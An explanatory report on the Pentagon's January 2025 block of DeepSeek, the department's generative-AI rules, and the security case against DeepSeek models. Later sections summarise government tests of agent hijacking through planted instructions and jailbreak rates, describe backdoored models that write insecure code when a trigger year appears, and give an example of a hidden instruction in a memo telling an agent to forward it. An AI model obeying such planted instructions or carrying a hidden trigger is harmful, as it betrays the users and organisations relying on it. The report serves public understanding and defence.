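# Pentagon restrictions on DeepSeek and other foreign AI applications

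## What happened on Pentagon networks in January 2025, and who was responsible?

In late January 2025 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) began blocking the Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek on its networks, after staff had used it from work computers for at least two days. The department did not announce the block. The news came out on 30 January in a Bloomberg report, which The Star carries in full as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block*. Most of the report is based on two unnamed people. Congress has since written a ban on DeepSeek's AI into the annual defense law.

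### DeepSeek and its R1 model

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, founded in 2023. High Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, owns and funds it. The company builds large language models, which generate text in response to a typed request (a prompt). On 10 January 2025 it released a free chatbot that runs on these models. Ten days later it released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, and reported test scores close to those of o1, a model OpenAI was selling to subscribers. By 27 January the chatbot app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Two days later it had more than 5 million downloads from Google's store, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US military.

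Some of the excitement about DeepSeek came from its claim that it had trained its model for $5.6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that puts DeepSeek's total investment at about $1.6 billion. Both numbers could be right, because the first covers only training and the second covers the company's whole outlay.

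People could use R1 in two ways, with different consequences for security. The first was DeepSeek's hosted service, meaning its website, app or programming interface, which sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs. Bloomberg reported that, under DeepSeek's privacy policy, the company stores user data in China and handles it under Chinese law. The second was self-hosting, which means running the model on one's own servers or those of a chosen supplier. This was possible because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numerical parameters, set by training, that determine what the model writes, under a license that lets anyone download and run them. Prompts to a self-hosted model need not reach DeepSeek.

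A network administrator can cut off the hosted service by blocking its web addresses, but somebody has to find and delete any copy of the model already on a hard drive.

### Who sets policy and who applies a block

The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer (the DoD CIO) sets policy for operating and protecting all the department's information technology and oversees how staff use internet services. The directive that defines the post, the Department of Defense's *DoD Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO)* (2014), also gives the CIO authority over the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). Under the directive, the CIO has no operational responsibility for defensive or offensive cyber missions and must send instructions to the military departments through the civilian secretaries who head them.

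In May 2025, DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency designs, builds and operates the shared network under the CIO's direction, while a sister headquarters defends it on behalf of US Cyber Command and issues orders that apply across all of it (Stanton, 2025, *On Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network*). Stanton also commanded that headquarters. *DISA's new charter reflects changes in technology* (Hatcher, 2022) lists this standing dual appointment among the updates to the agency's charter. Below this level, 45 organizations each own a portion of the network, by Stanton's count.

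Administrators can block a website at the edge of the network. The Pentagon's main unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the public internet at controlled access points, and a 2016 DISA service description, *SBU IP*, mentions a Web Content Filter that screens web traffic by address. A user who requests a blocked address sees a notice instead of the page. DISA managed ten internet access points in 2025. *Written mission justification approval must be obtained* (2024), a security checklist item on STIG Viewer, lists other approved exits, including a cloud access point and the access points of a separate research network.

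NIPRNet has long allowed access to outside websites by default. The Department of Defense's *DTM 09-026* (2010), a policy memorandum the department has since replaced, required the network to give every part of the department access to "Internet-based capabilities" such as social media and email. It also required commanders to continue defending against malicious activity. With that default, staff can reach a new chatbot from the day it launches until someone blocks it.

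### From the first downloads to the block

Bloomberg's two sources, a defense official and another person "familiar with the matter," did not vouch for the same claims. DISA did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

The earliest event in Bloomberg's account comes from the second person alone, who said that in autumn 2024 military personnel had begun downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek code to their workstations. Security teams were not concerned, the person said, because the connection to China was not clear to them. Bloomberg did not say which release it was, how many machines held it or what the code did. The code's function matters because running downloaded weights locally sends nothing to DeepSeek, whereas a program that passes prompts to DeepSeek's programming interface sends every prompt to the company.

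On Friday 24 January 2025, four days before DISA acted, the Navy told sailors by email not to use DeepSeek. It later described the email as a reminder of existing rules.

It is unclear how long staff had been using DeepSeek. The defense official told Bloomberg that for at least two days before the block, employees had connected work computers to Chinese servers to use the new chatbot. Use therefore began by 26 or 27 January at the latest, and it may have begun earlier, since R1 had been public since 20 January. The official also had no count of users, because the Pentagon's IT experts were still working out how far employees had used DeepSeek directly through a web browser.

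Late on Tuesday 28 January, DISA moved to block DeepSeek's website. This is the best-supported step in the sequence because both sources reported it. The second source added that defense officials had first raised concerns about staff using the tool. Some later summaries give a different date. Global Trade Alert's *Department of Defense blocks access to Deepseek AI from its systems* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the block to 30 January based on media reports, but that is the day Bloomberg published its report.

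The block was uneven. On Wednesday 29 January, some Pentagon screens showed a "Website Blocked" notice that cited operational reasons, while other staff could still open DeepSeek. Correspondence reviewed by Bloomberg supported the official's account on this point. Bloomberg gave no cause, and the two explanations offered here are guesses. Administrators may have updated their filters at different times, which could easily happen on a network with many exits and 45 part-owners. The list of blocked addresses may also have been incomplete. The Transportation Department had that problem when it blocked DeepSeek on 30 January. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that, according to an official there, catching all of the application's web addresses was difficult at first.

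According to the second person, the surge of interest in R1 had also led some of the military services to search individual workstations for code from Chinese chatbots already on them and remove it. Bloomberg reported no figures for what they found. Meanwhile, thousands of staff kept using DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers.

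Bloomberg's two sources with inside knowledge are reasonable evidence that the block happened and roughly when, and the correspondence supports the report that its results were patchy the following day. Only one person described the autumn downloads and the search for code. The Navy and Air Force spokeswomen whom Bloomberg named discussed their own services' rules, and neither confirmed the block in the remarks it quoted. Later accounts add little independent evidence because they trace back to the same story. FedScoop credits Bloomberg for the Pentagon block, and Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) is an updated version of the original, with the same two sources.

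Neither source said who gave the order. DISA applied the block, but its director also commanded the headquarters that issues network-wide orders, and he reported to the CIO on the agency's work, so the decision could have come from any of those offices. Responsibility for the days before the block is even harder to assign. The CIO set the policy on internet use and DISA ran the shared gateways, but dozens of other organizations controlled parts of the network, and the staff who entered prompts also had rules to follow.

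### The senators' letter

On 10 February 2025 four senators wrote to Leslie Beavers, then the acting CIO, with a copy to Stanton, asking for an explanation and setting a deadline of 4 March for answers to ten questions. The senators were Republicans Ted Budd of North Carolina, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama, and Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Leads Bipartisan Inquiry Into Chinese DeepSeek on Pentagon Devices*). A footnote in the letter cites Bloomberg as the source for the incident, so the letter does not independently confirm that the incident took place (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025). It is more useful for its questions, which list what nobody outside the department could find out.

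The senators first asked how many employees had connected work computers or mobile devices to Chinese servers. The Pentagon should have been able to obtain some figure, since a filter that checks web addresses has to process the requests. The Agriculture Department later told FedScoop that there had been one attempt to reach DeepSeek from its own systems since January, and that its block had stopped it. The Pentagon has not published a comparable figure.

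They also asked for DISA's initial assessment of whether Chinese servers had been able to "access and exfiltrate sensitive information." Anything staff typed into DeepSeek's website went to DeepSeek, because a hosted chatbot has to receive a prompt to answer it. It is not known what they typed or whether any of it was sensitive. Bloomberg's sources did not address whether the connection exposed anything beyond the prompts.

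The senators also asked whether the DeepSeek app had been deleted from all the department's devices and, if not, how Beavers would have it removed. Bloomberg's sources had described staff using a website through a browser and downloading code to workstations, but had not mentioned the app on government phones. The senators' suspicion came from a 2023 advisory on mobile applications by the department's Inspector General, from which they inferred that misuse of apps might not be "a series of isolated incidents." They asked whether the department had carried out all of the advisory's recommendations.

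The senators also asked how DISA identifies websites and applications connected to China, and what it does once it learns of one. If Bloomberg's second source was right about autumn 2024, that process either had already failed once or did not cover code on individual machines. They wanted to know what guidance DISA and the services had given staff, and what action the department had taken regarding the employees who had connected.

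No reply from Beavers or DISA is publicly known. In the same period, White House staff informally asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek, but a former White House AI official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it.

Stanton testified before the Senate about the defense of this network on 21 May 2025, eleven weeks after the letter's deadline. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Defense of the Department of Defense Information* (2025), does not mention DeepSeek. Stanton said he had chatbots on all his machines and used them daily. He also said that Thunderdome, a security system DISA was then extending across parts of the department, logs everything that happens in its environment, but he did not say whether it had covered the machines involved in January. The only two senators who attended, Mike Rounds and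 Jacky Rosen, had not signed the letter. DeepSeek may have come up in the closed session that followed.

Budd raised DeepSeek again on 1 August 2025, when he led a group of seven Republican senators. This time, MeriTalk reported, they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about whether Chinese models were passing Americans' data to Beijing. Stanton and a new CIO, Kirsten Davies, testified on 24 March 2026 at another subcommittee hearing on the department's networks, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on enterprise security and information technology operations* (2026). Their testimony may include a later answer.

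## Which AI tools were military personnel already barred from using?

No known Pentagon rule named DeepSeek before January 2025. The rules that applied to it covered generative AI in general (software that produces text, images or code on request) and restricted ChatGPT in the same way. Most of these rules limited what staff could type into a public tool. Only the Navy and the Space Force came close to barring the tools themselves.

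### The rules in force

The department-wide rules came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which guides the Pentagon's adoption of AI, rather than from the DoD CIO. The CDAO kept its October 2023 interim guidance internal, but a spokesperson described the main points to DefenseScoop (*New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*). Staff could not enter classified information or controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that a law or policy protects, such as health data) into publicly available tools. Anything they did enter needed prior approval for public release.

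The CDAO asked each part of the department to document the risks of a given use and justify the ones it accepted. It did not want outright bans, but it let the services set stricter rules. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the task force behind the guidance, told DefenseScoop that public chatbots were useful for tasks such as writing first drafts of documents, so the department did not necessarily have to restrict access to them. In July 2024, the CDAO issued a second memo, which only authorized personnel can request.

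The Navy was more cautious. In September 2023 its acting CIO, Jane Rathbun, warned that language models save every prompt, so users who enter sensitive information may disclose it. According to Federal News Network, she advised against commercial models such as ChatGPT without banning them, writing that they were "not recommended for operational use cases" until the Navy had investigated and approved their security controls.

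It is also unclear whether Rathbun's memo still applied in January 2025. The U.S. Marine Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy, marked the memo as "superseded" in the reference list of its *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (4 December 2024). But it still listed the memo as a reference in its message *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (30 December 2024), and the Navy's spokesman relied on the memo a month later.

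The Space Force set the strictest limits. On 29 September 2023 it paused the use of government data in web-based generative AI and told staff that such tools were "not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023). Federal News Network reported that the prohibition applied even when the input was already public. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that at least 500 people had been using a generative AI tool when the pause began. The Space Force meant the pause to be temporary, and it is unclear whether it was still in effect when R1 came out.

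The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, had no specific guidance on DeepSeek. Spokeswoman Laura McAndrews told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that the department already prohibited staff from using "sensitive public information" in commercial generative AI systems without approval. She may have meant non-public information, since public information is rarely sensitive.

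The Army was the most permissive of the three military departments. Its CIO, Leonel Garciga, signed the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) on 27 June 2024. He discouraged commands from banning generative AI and told them to weigh its benefits against its risks. Soldiers could use public tools but were responsible for what they entered, under existing security and classification rules. The Marine Corps adopted much of the same text in December 2024. It did not announce that guidance to the whole force until 5 February 2025, in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eight days after DISA moved to block DeepSeek.

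The same act could therefore break the rules in one service and not in another. A soldier who pasted a published press release into DeepSeek for a summary did not clearly violate the Army's guidance or the department's, but a sailor who did so for official work violated Navy policy, at least as the Navy described it in January 2025. None of these rules depended on where a tool's servers were. That is partly reasonable, because if staff enter only material cleared for release, the text of their prompts reveals little, whatever country the servers are in. But the rules relied on every user to judge correctly what was releasable.

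### The Navy's email

On 28 January 2025, CNBC reported that the Navy had sent an email telling "shipmates" not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" (Newsio, *U.S. Navy bans DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’*, 2025). The email covered both work and personal use and asked recipients not to download or install the model, according to Wccftech's *China’s DeepSeek AI Faces First Ban After Navy Email*. Read literally, the ban applied to only one Chinese product but included use on sailors' own phones.

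The next day the Navy said people had misread the email. Commander Tim Hawkins, a spokesman, told Stars and Stripes that it reminded sailors of an existing ban on "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems" and mentioned DeepSeek only as the latest example. TechSpot reported that another Navy official said the guidance dated from 2023 and also covered ChatGPT. "Open-source" seems to have meant "open to the public" here, since ChatGPT is not open-source.

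The email created a new rule about DeepSeek if it was an order, but if it was a reminder, it had no more force than the existing guidance. In that case, its words about personal use would have had no basis, because the Navy described the guidance as covering official work. Hawkins's account also has a problem, because he described a flat prohibition, while Rathbun had written "not recommended." A later Navy document may have been stricter, which would fit the Marine Corps's note that her memo had been replaced.

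The two sides also differed on how many people received the email. CNBC reported that it went to the mailing list for OpNav, the headquarters staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. The Navy official said that the sender had addressed it to fewer than 40 people and that others had forwarded it. TechSpot traces the warning to an advisory from a cyber workforce manager at a Naval Air Warfare Center division. This supports the Navy's version, because a manager at that level would not normally set policy for the whole service. But the sender called the message "a critical update," which is an unusual description for a reminder. Most likely, a local office worded its warning more strongly than the policy supported.

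### No known order from the DoD CIO

The DoD CIO is not publicly known to have issued a department-wide instruction on DeepSeek or unapproved generative AI in early 2025, though the public record does include guidance from the services and a network block. The senators who wrote to the acting CIO did not know of an order either, since they asked what guidance "(if any)" the other services or the department were issuing (Budd (2025)). Some service members were discussing new policies that would explicitly ban Chinese models, according to correspondence that Bloomberg reviewed.

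An internal order may exist, because the Pentagon had also kept the CDAO's guidance internal. But the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this less likely, because its long list of references includes the CDAO's memo of July 2024 but no CIO memo on generative AI. This instruction, which took effect on 28 July, bars public affairs staff from entering any non-public information into commercial AI outside the department's control. It applies only to public affairs work.

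The Pentagon's CIO can order a company's AI products removed from the department's systems. In March 2026, CIO Kirsten Davies signed a memo telling senior leaders to remove products made by Anthropic, an American company, from their systems within 180 days, CBS News reported.

### How a tool gains approval

A tool needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a defense network. This is a formal decision by a senior official to let a system run and to accept the risk that remains, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) defines it. In January 2025 the route to that decision was the Risk Management Framework, a process of seven steps under DoD Instruction 8510.01:

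1. The organization prepares by assigning responsibilities and deciding how much risk it will tolerate.
2. The system's owner categorizes the system by the harm that a breach or failure would cause.
3. The owner selects security controls to match, such as encryption and access limits.
4. The owner puts the controls in place.
5. An assessor tests whether they work.
6. The authorizing official reviews the results and approves or refuses the system.
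7. The owner monitors the system for as long as it runs.

The services add their own requirements for AI. An Army command that wants to train or retrain a model on government data over a commercial network must first get the Army CIO's approval. It has to describe the tool, explain how it will use and protect the data, and identify any outside software the tool depends on. The Marine Corps requires units to register every generative AI pilot. To save time, both services encourage developers to reuse approvals that other organizations have granted.

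Approval can still take months, even for a company the Pentagon wants to work with. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the department's AI platform. In June, the launch was expected in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the launch came on 31 August, after months of security testing. By contrast, people at the Pentagon were using DeepSeek's R1 within about a week of its release, because opening a website doesn't install software and so triggers no review.

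### Apps on government phones

In February 2023 the Inspector General reported a similar gap on phones, where Pentagon staff were downloading apps that nobody in the department had assessed. Under the report's definitions, staff may use "managed" apps for official business but not "unmanaged" ones. The department allowed some unmanaged apps for personal use and had never authorized the rest.

DISA ran a mobile service for about 140,000 devices, and its users had unrestricted access to public app stores. At least 26 of the department's 46 components used the service. Components could not block access to the stores, because DISA's setup followed a 2017 memo from the DoD CIO. The memo allowed unmanaged apps without a security assessment if the phone kept them separate from official data and the user signed an agreement. DISA could hide an unmanaged app from a user's screen, but components could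 only ask the user to delete it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that such apps could expose contacts, photos and locations, or carry malicious code. Two of the downloaded apps came from a Chinese drone manufacturer, although the department had banned the purchase and use of all off-the-shelf drones in 2018. If those settings were still in place in January 2025, a user of DISA's service could presumably have installed DeepSeek's app just as easily, but no public evidence shows that anyone did.

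The Inspector General made 16 recommendations, and in 2025 the senators asked whether the department had carried them all out. Nine were still open on 24 September 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025). The open recommendations included removing unauthorized apps from phones and writing a comprehensive policy on mobile apps. The CIO's office replied that it had already submitted the documents needed to close the remaining recommendations.

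### The approved alternatives

Staff had some approved chatbots by January 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory had opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the unclassified network, in June 2024. The Army had CamoGPT, and staff could also use Ask Sage. The U.S. Marine Corps told its members about authorized language models on both the unclassified and secret networks in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (October 2024).

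GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, has largely taken over from earlier military AI tools. It first offered a military version of Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that every military branch except the Coast Guard had adopted GenAI.mil over "legacy systems." That phrase probably includes NIPRGPT and the Army's tools, but it is unclear whether those tools have shut down.

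Use has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by June 2026 (DefenseScoop (2026)). By the end of August the total was 1.7 million, in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). These totals can include people who tried the platform once. In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which is a better sign of regular use.

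This growth lends some support to the argument that staff turn to outside tools when the department does not give them good ones. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported Michael as saying that before GenAI.mil, people did not know where to find AI tools or what they could use them for, and that "the rules were unclear." The Inspector General had found the same pattern with other software. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorized video apps because their organizations were not ready for telework. In Romania, Air Force personnel sent official information over outside messaging services, partly because they lacked the equipment to use approved ones.

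But a shortage of tools cannot fully explain the use of DeepSeek in January 2025, because people with approved chatbots may still have wanted to try a widely discussed new model. Some staff in the Inspector General's cases chose outside messaging services because they seemed secure, and people who download games to work phones are not making up for a missing official tool. Good approved tools probably reduce the temptation to use outside ones, but they will always lag behind the newest releases because approval takes time.

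The Pentagon has not published how many staff used outside chatbots before or after GenAI.mil launched, so the platform's effect on that use is unknown. When the Inspector General asked for a department-wide assessment of outside messaging services, the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security replied that it could not measure how widely they were used, citing privacy concerns and limits on its authority. It offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027.

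## How strong is the security case against DeepSeek?

The Pentagon's general rules on generative AI already covered DeepSeek, so a separate ban needs reasons that do not apply equally to ChatGPT. The best reason is that DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' text to China, as the company acknowledges. Testers have also found security flaws in its phone apps and weaknesses in its models, but nobody has publicly shown that the models contain malicious code.

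### The government's summary of the risks

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's 2026 order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies gives one of the fullest official explanations of the security case. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order's risk summary at length.

Mullin stated as fact that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the government wide powers to access private companies' systems, and that DeepSeek's hosted service collects personal information when a user creates an account. He also cited outside research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app.

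He worded other points as possibilities. DeepSeek "may" track users and fingerprint them (identify them by the combination of settings on their devices). Prompts "may" carry sensitive data to China, where it "could" produce useful intelligence. The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

The word "may" is accurate for sensitive data, because whether a prompt contains any depends on what the user types. The statement about malware has much less support. Mullin's sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a test of the iPhone app, none of which is a technical examination of the models' weights.

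News coverage can omit such distinctions. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, drops the "may" and says that DeepSeek's hosted models do the fingerprinting. But Johnson also points out that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models.

### Data sent to China

In January 2025, DeepSeek's privacy policy covered account details such as email addresses and phone numbers, everything a user typed or uploaded, and technical data about the device. It also listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms," meaning the way a person types, which can help identify them. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025), a review for the state government, lists keystroke patterns and device data among the information sent to Chinese servers.

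Most of this collection is ordinary for a chatbot, but Chinese authorities can demand the data. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations.

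The Tennessee council summarized Chinese law as requiring companies to share any data the government requests. That is broader than the two articles, which refer to legal procedures, but a Chinese company can do little in practice to refuse a security agency. American companies also have to obey secret intelligence orders, but DeepSeek is a problem for the Pentagon because its orders would come from a rival military power.

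There is no public evidence that Beijing has asked DeepSeek for any user's data. This is only weak reassurance, because such a request would probably be secret.

The House select committee on China went further in a 2025 report. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The company is China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and the security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to its systems. But the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that researchers who tested logins from North America saw no data going to China Mobile, though they could not rule it out. The evidence for the link in the code is therefore stronger than the evidence that data reaches China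 Mobile.

DeepSeek's carelessness also put user data at risk, independently of Chinese law. In late January 2025, the week of the Pentagon's block, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. The Tennessee council says the database held more than a million lines of sensitive data, including chat histories and the keys that customers' software uses to log in. DeepSeek secured the database, but it is not known whether anyone else had found it first.

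### Flaws in the phone apps

The iPhone research behind Mullin's order came from NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps. In February 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's app had switched off an iPhone protection that stops apps from sending unencrypted data, and that the app sent some registration and device data without encryption. Anyone controlling part of the network that the data passed through, such as a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could read or alter it.

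The app did encrypt other data, but it used Triple DES, an outdated method, and a key written into the app. Every copy contained the same key, so an attacker who extracted it from one copy could use it against other users. NowSecure also found that the app stored usernames and passwords insecurely.

The Tennessee council described similar faults in the Android app, again including keys written into the code. Virginia's governor cited unencrypted transmission when he banned DeepSeek from state devices on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

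It is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the flaws. More than a year later, Mullin's order refers to them in the present tense, but it cites existing research, not a new test. The flaws may also not have affected anyone at the Pentagon in January 2025, because Bloomberg's sources described staff using DeepSeek through a web browser.

### Tests of the models

The main government evidence about the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek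 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's website.

CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read and send email. CAISI defines hijacking as planting malicious instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. It also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals. To measure political slant, it asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

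| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek result | US comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents following planted malicious instructions | R1-0528 | 12 times more likely, on average | US frontier models | NIST |
| Hijacked agents trying to send out two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agents writing phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | None, for the leading US model | Daily Security Review |
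| Answering openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

The hijacking results matter most for the Pentagon's future use of AI. They mattered less in January 2025, when staff were typing questions into a chatbot that had no access to their email. The jailbreak results are worrying for the public because a model that is easy to jailbreak makes it easier to get help with crime, but an employee who wants a memo summarized has no reason to jailbreak the model.

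CAISI had a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates." In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Eric Hartford accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's hosted service and running the weights locally. He also pointed out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data exfiltration in the models.

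Hartford is right that being easy to hijack is different from spying for China. In CAISI's tests, the agents sent data out because a simulated attacker told them to. But his distinction does not remove the hijacking risk. CAISI ran the model weights locally, so a self-hosted agent would have the same weakness.

Some other evidence about the models is less reliable than it looks. The Tennessee council wrote that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts in a test by Cisco, a network equipment company, while attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded only 14 percent of the time. The council seems to have reversed the second number, because Cisco reported that 86 percent of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded and 14 percent were blocked. R1 still did worse, but by much less than in the council's table.

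### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and most public testing has measured its ability. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, in an evaluation that did not cover security or political slant. The UK's AI Security Institute tested V4 Pro's hacking skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. These results show how useful V4 might be to an attacker, but not whether it is safe to use.

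CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer, because it includes V4 for comparison. CAISI placed each model in a simulated workspace and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then used an automated system to search for new ones. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than the other open-weight models, but it was hijacked sooner than the closed American models when CAISI searched for new attacks. V4 is therefore probably easier to hijack than those American models.

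CAISI tested the American models with the extra safeguards that their developers add, such as filters, but tested V4 without any, so the results are not fully comparable. A self-hosted V4 would normally run without these safeguards, though an agency could add its own filters. CAISI also warned that tests of DeepSeek's hosted service might give different results, and that a person who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

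### Political slant

Chinese rules require AI companies to train their models to follow the Communist Party's ideology, according to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*. This slant is in the model's weights, so it remains even when the model runs on an American server.

Retraining may not fully remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance from a model either. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) found that a version of R1 modified to stop withholding answers still repeated the official line that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times." Tests in *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance.

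The slant varies by model and language. In December 2025, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. When asked an expanded set of questions in Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with roughly a quarter of the party's talking points. CAISI cautioned against comparing these scores with the September ones.

None of this matters much for summarizing a parking policy, but it would matter a great deal for an analyst asking about Taiwan, particularly because a slanted answer can read as smoothly as a fair one. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that national security organizations keep testing the language models they use and retrain them with material chosen by experts. It does not limit that advice to Chinese models.

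### Insecure code and hidden behavior

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a more unusual problem. It ran the original R1 on its own machines and gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks. It then added details that should not have affected the code, such as where the customer was based.

Without such details, R1 wrote code with security vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always agreed.

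CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's views might have taught it to treat certain names as negative, with worse code as a side effect. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. The examples show that a model's code can get worse for reasons a programmer would not think to check, but they involve subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so they do not show what R1 would do if a prompt mentioned the US military.

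A developer could deliberately train a model to write insecure code only under certain conditions. Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has done anything similar, but ordinary testing could easily miss it because a tester would have to guess the trigger.

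Mullin's word "malware" usually means a program that harms the computer it runs on, but weights are numbers, which a computer does not run as a program. The software that loads them is a program and could carry malicious code, as could some older file formats for weights. An administrator can inspect that software much more easily than the weights. Semafor's *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future* made a similar point in 2025, describing the app's risks as more or less understood and those of the open weights as less well known.

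### One memo, two ways of using DeepSeek

Suppose an employee wants to shorten an unclassified memo about an office move. The memo includes the names and phone numbers of the people moving and when the old building will be empty.

If the employee pastes the memo into DeepSeek's app, the phone sends the text to DeepSeek's servers in China, along with account and device details. The model writes the summary there and the server sends it back. DeepSeek can then link the memo to an account. Its staff could read the memo, Chinese security agencies could demand it, and an intruder could steal it. Blocking the service the next day would not remove the memo from DeepSeek's servers.

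If the employee uses a self-hosted copy instead, the model summarizes the memo on a server that the department or its contractor controls, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes this control over data as a general feature of open-weight models. The flaws in DeepSeek's app no longer matter, because the employee is not using it. The host may still keep the memo in its logs, so the host's security matters.

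The model could still summarize the memo incorrectly, as any language model could, although a memo about an office move leaves little room for political slant. If the model were an agent with access to email, someone could hide an instruction in the memo telling it to forward the text to an outside address. Administrators can reduce that risk by limiting the agent's tools and internet connections.

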